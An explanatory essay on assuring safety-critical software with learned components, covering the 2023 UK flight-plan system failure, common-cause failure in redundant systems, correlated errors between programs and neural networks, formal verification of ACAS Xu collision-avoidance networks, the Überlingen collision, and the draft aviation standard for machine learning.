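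The failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. The disruption also harmed some people's health. Passengers had packed medication in suitcases they could not reach, and one disabled woman, stranded in Portugal with her family, had still not fully recovered several months later.

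Both outcomes came from the same design decision to stop processing all plans because of a problem with one. NATS told the panel that the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. The supplier said that losing a message might corrupt later ones that amended it. The panel was not persuaded and concluded that the system should have been able to set the problem plan aside and continue. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should never have let the backup receive data that had just stopped the main unit.

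I find the panel's view convincing because staff were already handling rejected plans by hand, and one more would have taken them a few minutes. Preparing for a complete stop is much more expensive. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the automatic capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff and £10.75 million a year, and that so much typing would introduce errors.

The sector's assurance practice focused on safety in the air, and by that measure it worked. The CAA chooses which changes to audit mainly by their safety risk. It audited none of the upgrades to FPRSA-R, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. But counting only collisions misses the disruption caused when a system shuts down. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider how much traffic the airspace could handle if a system failed. A safety case for a learned component could have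 the same gap if it showed that an independent monitor would always shut the component down in time but left out how the shutdown would affect the people who depend on it.

### The common-cause calculation

Engineers use a simple model to estimate how much a backup helps. Let p be the probability that one unit fails during some period, such as a year. Let b be the fraction of those failures whose cause also disables the other unit. A shared cause then strikes with probability bp, and each unit fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − b)p. Both units are lost if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures coincide:

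P(both fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

For p = 0.001, the results are:

| Shared fraction b | Shared cause | Two separate failures | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The backup makes a total failure a thousand times less likely if the units share no failures, but only about ten times less likely if they share a tenth of them. In the second case, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and a third identical unit would hardly help because the same cause would disable it too. To come within a factor of two of the thousandfold reduction, the shared fraction b would have to be about 0.001.

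For FPRSA-R, b depended on the type of fault. The two units had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in separate rooms, so a blown power supply in one was unlikely to affect the other (b close to 0). They ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so a programming error would affect both (b = 1). NATS and the supplier told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures, which it was well suited to handle. Cars that all run the same frozen neural network are just as exposed to a shared error.

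### Would a different program have helped?

The obvious remedy is to run a different program on the backup. NATS already does this for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing, integrating and assuring a second program is expensive. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain which systems have different software on the backup and which do not. The recommendation did not require NATS to write a second flight-plan program. NATS produced a review and a policy document, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), and the CAA's December 2025 status report lists the recommendation as complete.

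In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the problem plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version made the same faulty search, but a separate check detected that the result was invalid. The software sent the plan to staff and went on processing the others. The 2021 rewrite lacked this check, so the update introduced the failure. A backup with the check would have kept the service running even if it had the same search fault.

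One flight plan cannot show how often different programs fail together. The best-known evidence comes from the experiment with 27 programs that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, were given the same specification and worked separately, each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

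Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. In a fuller follow-up study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that programs sometimes failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated.

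The published counts also give a rough value for b. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and two picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so the formula gives a b of about 0.02. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million. Different programs therefore failed together much less often than identical copies would, for which b is 1, but roughly 36 times as often as independent failures would predict.

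### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programmers were students working casually on a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a short specification left little room for different designs. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

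Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voting system compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. They found no sign that the Los Angeles team had tested for that. They said their own specification was short because it left out algorithms, which gave programmers more freedom. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its results also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and one of the critics had worked on it.

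The reply is strong on independence, but the critics reasonably questioned how far the result extends. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. They never claimed that using several versions was useless. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 to 0.00004, an improvement of about 18 times, compared with about 600 times if failures had been independent. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still described the subject as open to debate in 2005.

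Cost may soon be less of an obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program cheaply. This removes only part of the cost NATS described, since someone still has to integrate and assure each version. If the same model writes every version, it may also misinterpret the same line of the specification each time.

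### Do separately trained networks make the same errors?

Two neural networks can differ in design, starting weights and training data, but research on image recognition suggests that changing the design alone does little to prevent shared errors. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of different networks one picture at a time. Even when their designs differed, the networks tended to fail on the same pictures far more often than their accuracy alone would predict. Their overlap with human errors was only a little above chance. This is some reason to prefer a person, or a method unlike a neural network, as the second check.

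More recently, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 general-purpose models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across companies and designs. Better models may therefore fail less often and still be poor backups for one another.

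Neither study tested control systems, so neither gives a value of b for two engine controllers or two traffic forecasters. An engineer would have to measure b on the task, including on rare inputs.

FPRSA-R detected that its result was impossible and stopped, whereas an ordinary neural network returns an answer for almost any input. If two networks both placed the exit from UK airspace in North Dakota, comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. A simple hand-written rule that an aircraft must enter UK airspace before leaving it would catch the error, however the route was produced.

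## A neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions

A hand-written check can catch an impossible answer, such as a route that leaves a country before entering it. It is much less useful for catching an answer that is possible but wrong. A left turn, for example, can prevent a collision or cause one, depending on where the other aircraft is and how fast both are moving. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a neural network makes such decisions safely, and one of their most studied examples is a collision-avoidance system for drones.

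### From rules to a table of costs

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. It measures the distance to nearby aircraft from the time their transponders take to reply. If a collision looks possible, it advises the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. TCAS contains no machine learning. Its hand-written rules extend both flight paths in straight lines, assume that the pilots will respond after five seconds, and pick the direction that gives the most separation. Engineers added many more rules over the years to cope with sensor errors and slow responses. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop TCAS, says that nobody could still justify some of these rules.

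The laboratory then designed a successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that engineers now describe the problem instead of writing the rules, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation. The description has four parts. The states are the possible combinations of the two aircraft's positions and speeds, of which there are as many as 10 million. The actions are the advisories the system can give, including no advisory. Probabilities describe how each action is likely to change the state, allowing for pilots who respond late. Each outcome also has a penalty, which is very large for a near collision, small for an alert, and somewhat larger than that if the system reverses its advice.

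The computer finds the best actions by dynamic programming, which means starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. In a much simplified example, the other aircraft (the intruder) flies level, and the two aircraft will pass each other in three steps. If they are then at the same level, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft drifts up one level with probability 25%, down one level with probability 25%, and otherwise stays where it is. After an advisory to climb, it rises one level with probability 90%; otherwise the pilot is slow and it stays where it is. An advisory to descend works the same way in the other direction.

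Suppose the aircraft are at the same level with one step left. The expected costs are:

- no advisory: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500
- climb: 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 110

Climbing is better, so this state has a penalty of 110. From one level above, climbing has a penalty of only 10, for the advisory, because neither outcome is a collision. The computer then uses these results to calculate the previous step. At the same level with two steps left, the penalty is 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 30 for climbing and 60 for waiting. Repeating the calculation once more completes the table.

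| Position | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels above | wait (4) | wait (2.5) | wait (0) |
| One level above | climb (13.4) | climb (11) | climb (10) |
| Same level | wait (20.5) | climb or descend (30) | climb or descend (110) |

In the entry for the same level with three steps left, the system stays silent even though the aircraft are heading straight for each other. They may drift apart without help, and if they don't, there is still time for an advisory. Waiting therefore has a lower penalty than climbing, 20.5 compared with 22.9. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of ACAS X, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

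The full table took about ten minutes to calculate on a desktop computer and occupied about 300 MB. Once a second in flight, the system estimates where the two aircraft might be, looks up the costs for each possibility and weights them by probability. In simulations, ACAS X nearly halved the collision risk compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. However, the table gives the best advice only for situations that the model describes. The engineers had not included approaches to parallel runways, so ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on those approaches.

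*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, says the family uses machine learning. That describes the table only loosely, because a computer calculates it from a model that engineers specified, although they built parts of that model from radar recordings. Researchers introduced machine learning in the stricter sense when they tried to make the table smaller.

### Replacing the table with 45 networks

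The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for helicopters. ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and the table for turns is much larger than the one for vertical manoeuvres. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
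- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The table covers 120 million combinations of inputs and gives a score for each of the five outputs. These 600 million scores take up over 2 GB, even after engineers shrank the table by a factor of 180. A modern phone could hold it easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore wanted a replacement that would run on older equipment, which meant it had to be smaller than about 120 MB.

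Julian and colleagues first trained one large neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to answer. They then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and gives five scores. Only one network runs for each calculation, and in their tests the small networks were slightly faster than the table. In the version that other researchers later analysed, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. All 45 together still take up about 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

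Compressing the table into a network can change its advice, because the best and second-best advisories often have similar scores and a small error can reverse their order. With ordinary training, the large network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The researchers raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could change which advisory scored best. Even so, the first set of 45 networks had 25% more near collisions in simulation than the table. One cause was a sharp jump in the table's scores for "clear of conflict", which the networks smoothed over. The researchers removed the jump from the training data and added it back afterwards with a formula.

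After this and one other change to the training, the networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. That difference is too small to mean much. The networks alerted slightly less often but reversed their advice in 3.1% of encounters, up from 2.7%.

These networks are frozen models and research prototypes. Airlines use TCAS in everyday service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites performance standards for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, but a standard only sets requirements for equipment and doesn't show that aircraft carry it. The networks are also not the logic in the ACAS Xu standard. Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics would be unprecedented.

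### How Reluplex checks a network

The table has a fixed number of entries, so a computer can check them all. A network also gives answers for every point in between, and no number of simulations can cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses formal verification to search for any input that would violate a stated property. If none exists, the property is proved.

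The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. This function, called a ReLU, has two cases, active and inactive, and is linear in each. If you choose which case applies to every unit, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether they have a solution. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

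A tiny example network from Katz and colleagues shows how splitting into cases works. It has one input, x, and two hidden units, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 2, and we want to prove that the output never reaches 2.5.

- If only the first unit is active, x is positive and the output is x, which is at most 2.
- If only the second unit is active, x is negative and the output is −x, which is at most 1.
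- If both units are in the same case, x must be 0 and so is the output.

No case reaches 2.5, so the property holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the first case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It begins with a trial solution in which some units break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. In the example, if x could only be between 0.5 and 2, the first unit would always be active and the second would always be inactive, so there would be nothing to split. For the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

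The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Situation | Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Distant and much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching head-on | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
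| Slower intruder close ahead, moving away | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four specific situations | The expected advisory | 1 each | Proved for all |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

In 171 checks, Reluplex proved the property being tested 130 times, refuted it 36 times and ran out of time on five. One property accounted for 35 of the failures. The researchers decided that these were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the property was at fault. The other failure, of a second property, was a real error, since the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the researchers planned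 to retrain the network.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Reluplex was slow, and one of the proofs took just over two days for a single network. The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for newer tools, which compete every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gave the tools 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks. The 2026 competition used the same number of checks and the same total time limit of six hours.

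*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 checks across 30 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output. When those limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, did most of the work on the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months.

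Tools can now check much larger networks than those for ACAS Xu. The largest in 2026 had 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But it recognises images, and checks on such networks usually test only whether small changes to one picture can alter the answer. An ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances and speeds, which is much closer to what a control system needs. The competition also includes networks for proving that a control system is stable, but these are tiny, and one has only 275 adjustable numbers.

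A proof's reliability also depends on the tool that produced it. The organisers often don't know the right answer to a check, so they award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. A tool that wrongly reports a proof is caught only if another tool finds the violation. Running several tools helps, but they may make the same mistakes, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Some of the tools use the same software library for calculating limits.

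Rounding is another weak point. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and two computers may round differently. In 2026, the organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample must lie exactly within the stated input range. They also standardised the software used to run the network, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on rounding and software details. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold in borderline cases when the network runs on an aircraft's computer.

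*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. This is closer to the failure rates that aviation regulators use, but it requires an assumption about how often each input occurs, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong probability.

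### Why a proved property does not make the flight safe

Reluplex proved that all 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching head-on, with the two aircraft flying at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the aircraft would collide even though the proof is correct and rules out an absurd answer.

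Preventing a mid-air collision depends on the advice the network gave over the previous minute and on how the aircraft moved in response. Closed-loop verification accounts for both by analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion, whereas a property of a single piece of advice covers neither.

Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, using assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If a path reached back to the edge of the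 system's range, about ten nautical miles, they had found a flight in which the drone followed the system's advice throughout and still had a near collision.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of possibilities finite. This gave about 1.27 million groups of near collisions to trace back. The search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the same failures occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding.

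In one collision, a fast intruder approached a slow drone, which began turning as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. A system with a longer range might have prevented this. Another collision is harder to excuse because the drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up from behind when the networks turned the drone back into that path.

A collision avoidance system cannot reasonably be required to prevent every collision, because a faster aircraft whose pilot is determined to hit a drone will succeed. Developers therefore usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. The networks can reduce that number overall and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without them. Whether regulators should tolerate such collisions if they are rare enough depends partly on policy and partly on what evidence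 would suffice for certification.

Ordinary simulation rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When their altitudes were converging, only about one batch in 14 contained any. The backward search also found failures at speeds where 150 million simulations had produced none.

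Bak and Tran proved safety for part of the speed range. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs never has a near collision under their assumptions. Airliners normally cruise more slowly than that, and few drones come close to it. The original networks failed just below that range, at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the rounded version, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product. The system would then behave like a large table, which computers can check case by case.

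*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses an existing proof about the motion of the aircraft, which lists the safe advisories in each situation. If the system always chooses from this list, the aircraft will never collide, however long the flight lasts. Researchers then only need to prove that the network always chooses from the list, which is a property of the network alone. This closes the gap in the Reluplex properties, because the property being proved comes from the motion of the aircraft instead of an engineer's idea of sensible advice.

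Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks for vertical advisories, which are separate from the ACAS Xu networks. They covered every encounter within the networks' range in which the intruder flies level, and ran a separate check for each of eight previous advisories. The checks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, and each revealed between about 5,000 and 49,000 separate regions of inputs that led to unsafe advice. In one example, the network advised a climb and then reversed to a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

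The two successful proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search found failures in both cases when the intruder was climbing or descending. Compression may not have caused every failure, since Teuber and colleagues note that earlier work also found unsafe advice in the original ACAS X design.

More recent work tries to correct the networks instead of proving that they are right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* pairs a network with a small table that stores the original table's advice wherever the network disagrees with it. If the network matched 95% of the entries, the small table would need to hold only the other 5%. This could restore the original advice at every point in the table, including the original mistakes. Another option is a monitor that overrides the network in flight whenever the network's advice is not on the proven list.

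### Überlingen and the other people in the loop

Both closed-loop studies assume that the intruder keeps to a simple path and does not react. In real encounters, the intruder may have its own collision-avoidance system, and a controller may be talking to one or both crews. A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany showed how collision-avoidance systems and controllers' instructions can interact, although it did not involve machine learning.

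On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed this less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

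The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly. When one unit selects a climb, it sends the other a message not to climb. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse. The simplified cost table above shows why they need this rule. When the aircraft are at the same level with two steps left, climbing and descending have the same cost, so the software needs a fixed way to break the tie. If both aircraft carry the same table and break ties in favour of descending, both will descend. Two copies of the same neural network would have the same problem. The version of ACAS X for airliners keeps the TCAS messages, partly because the two systems will have to work together for many years.

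At Überlingen, the two TCAS computers coordinated with each other, but the controller did not know they had issued any advisories. The rules also did not make it clear enough whether a crew should follow TCAS or the controller. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft conflicting instructions until the encounter is over.

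This rule is sensible because the onboard system has newer information and coordinates with the other aircraft. But the rule also removes a human check on the software. If a network wrongly reversed a climb to a descent, as in the example Teuber and colleagues found, a crew following the rule would descend.

The software also had a fault. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS would have prevented the collision if it had detected that the Tupolev was not climbing and reversed its advice to the Boeing. A later version, TCAS 7.1, changed the logic to handle this situation. European regulators gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to install it, more than 13 years after the accident.

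Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that this change repairs only one situation, and that making the logic robust in general requires a different design. TCAS assumes that pilots will respond in a standard way, whereas the ACAS X model includes a range of responses. ACAS X also recalculates expected costs each second from how the aircraft are actually moving. If the other aircraft keeps descending when it should be climbing, the expected cost of telling the pilot to keep descending rises until reversing the instruction has a lower expected cost. But reversing too readily is also dangerous, because the other crew may be about to comply. The small increase in reversals that Julian and colleagues found in their networks therefore deserves more attention than its size suggests.

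Coordination is harder for small aircraft, which may not be able to exchange TCAS messages. In 2012, Lincoln Laboratory was still working on an alternative that would add coordination information to the position reports aircraft already broadcast. Julian and colleagues simulated ten aircraft that all used the ACAS Xu networks, each responding to the most threatening other aircraft or to all the others combined. The closest pair passed 5,564 feet apart, although some aircraft reversed their turns on the way. This was a single example in which every aircraft followed the advice.

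## The aviation standard for machine learning

A manufacturer that wanted to fit a collision-avoidance network to an aircraft would have to convince a regulator that the software is safe enough to fly. The usual method assumes that people wrote the software line by line. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe has been drafting a standard for software that learned its behaviour from data. The standard, which will be numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, was still a draft on 5 December 2026.

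### How regulators approve ordinary software

Engineers assign each aircraft function a development assurance level (DAL), aviation's form of integrity level, from A to E according to the worst credible effect of a failure. Developers then follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), the standard for airborne software, and must meet more of its objectives at higher levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
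|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No set amount |

These rates are for large airliners and apply to the function as a whole. DO-178C does not translate them into a failure rate for the software. Meeting all 71 objectives shows that the developer's work was thorough, and regulators accept this because no practical test could measure a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

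Suppose a requirement states that a horn must sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. A programmer writes one line that checks both conditions and another that sounds the horn. The programmer also records which requirement each line serves, so a reviewer can trace requirements to code and code to requirements. Testers write their tests from the requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests run. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the line does something no requirement calls for.

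If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the tests required at levels C and B could miss the mistake. At level C, a single test with the gear up at 400 feet runs every statement. The horn sounds, as it should, so the test doesn't reveal the error. At level B, the decision must also come out the other way, so the testers might add a test with the gear down at 2,000 feet. The horn correctly stays silent, and the error is still hidden. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which requires a test with the gear down at 400 feet. The horn sounds when it shouldn't, which reveals the error. A good tester would probably try this at any level, but only level A requires it.

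Ground-based air traffic systems have an equivalent standard, DO-278A (ED-109A in Europe). It works the same way, but with six assurance levels, and the third corresponds to DAL C.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The committee began by reviewing the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems to assess whether they suit machine learning. SAE International published the result in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the committee found that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they have an interest in getting machine learning products approved.

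The first difficulty is with the requirements. Engineers use a neural network because nobody can write a rule about pixels that defines what a runway looks like, so the training images serve as the specification instead. If few of them show snow, the specification is in effect weaker for snow, although no engineer chose this.

Neural networks also fail on traceability. The code that runs a network is short, and every line traces to a requirement to multiply or add. But the network's weights determine its behaviour, and nobody can identify which of the 13,000 weights in an ACAS Xu network makes a drone turn left.

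Coverage loses its value for a neural network because almost every input exercises the whole network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. In the horn example, coverage revealed behaviour that nobody had asked for, but a neural network could meet the same coverage rule with a handful of test images and still mistake a motorway for a runway.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe some of these incompatibilities as fundamental, and note that the certification standards predate the recent rise of machine learning. More testing of the same kind would not resolve them, because engineers would still need something other than code to connect what they intended with what they built.

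### What the draft adds

In the draft, the data and the training process provide that link. The unit of approval is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models plus the data processing needed to run them. For a runway detector, the constituent would include the steps that adjust the brightness of the camera image and convert the network's output into positions. Including the processing is sensible because a network trained on brightened images can fail when somebody changes the brightening, even though the network is the same.

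Engineers still assess the safety of the whole system under existing standards, and programmers still write the final code under DO-178C. Between these two stages, developers define the constituent's requirements, collect and check the data, train the model, verify it and transfer it to the aircraft's hardware. Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The new steps add a second V, so the committee calls the process W-shaped. The idea came from a 2020 project between EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine learning for aircraft.

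SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, sets out the limits of the standard's first issue. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and only frozen models. It applies to airborne systems up to DAL C and ground systems up to the corresponding levels, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment requires level A or B. It also excludes human factors and information security, on which the committee is preparing separate reports.

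### A runway detector from start to finish

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) lists the steps in order: the system's operational domain, the constituent's operational domain, the dataset, the model, a description of the model, and the target hardware. The paper concerns a different task, but the same steps would apply to a network that finds a runway in camera images. Except where a source is named, the figures below are invented.

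A camera in the nose photographs the runway during the approach. A neural network marks the runway's corners, and ordinary software uses them to calculate how far left or right of the centreline the aircraft is. The pilot sees the result beside the normal instruments. A wrong value could mislead a busy crew, but the other instruments would contradict it. If the safety assessment grades this failure as major, the system is assigned design assurance level (DAL) C.

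The developers define the domain as 50 airports, daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, and the part of the approach from 3 km to 1 km before the runway. They then restate these conditions in terms of the network's input. "Daylight" becomes a range of sun angles and image brightness, and the distance becomes a range of runway sizes in pixels.

The display must be accurate to within 10 metres. One pixel covers 0.25 metres at a distance of 1 km, and proportionally more at greater distances. Suppose the aircraft is 3 km from a runway that is 2 km long. If it moves 10 metres sideways, the near end of the runway shifts by 13.3 pixels in the image and the far end by 8. Turning the nose slightly shifts both ends by the same amount, so only the 5.3-pixel difference between the two shifts shows that the aircraft has moved sideways. At 1 km from the runway, the difference would be 26.7 pixels. The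 distant case is harder, so the developers require the constituent to measure the difference to within 5 pixels. They allow a larger error in at most one image in 1,000.

**Data.** *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how one group of developers prepared images for such a network. Outside contractors marked the visible edges of each runway, and the developers derived the corners from the edges. The labels need checking, because a three-pixel labelling mistake uses up more than half of the permitted error. The images must also cover the conditions the network is meant to handle. Fifty airports, two landing directions, four positions of the sun, and dry, wet or snowy surfaces make 1,200 combinations. Ten approaches for each would take 12,000 flights, and some combinations may occur only a few days a year. Public collections such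 as *LARD 2.0* (2026), which provides datasets and benchmarks for landing systems, can help, but the developers still have to show that the images resemble those their own camera will produce.

The same developers proposed that a separate certification team withhold part of every batch of images from the engineers who train the network, so that they cannot tune it to the test. This protection weakens if the engineers can retake the test. An inadequate network with a 5% chance of passing by luck has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The certification team therefore needs to use new images for later attempts or limit the number of attempts.

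They also wanted the training images to include every runway the aircraft would use, which they called healthy overfitting. This removes one source of distribution shift, because no runway will be new to the network. But good results then reveal little about how the network would perform at other airports, and even a known runway changes when the airport repaints its markings or moves the point where aircraft may touch down. The network therefore has to be used only at the listed airports, and somebody has to watch for building work there.

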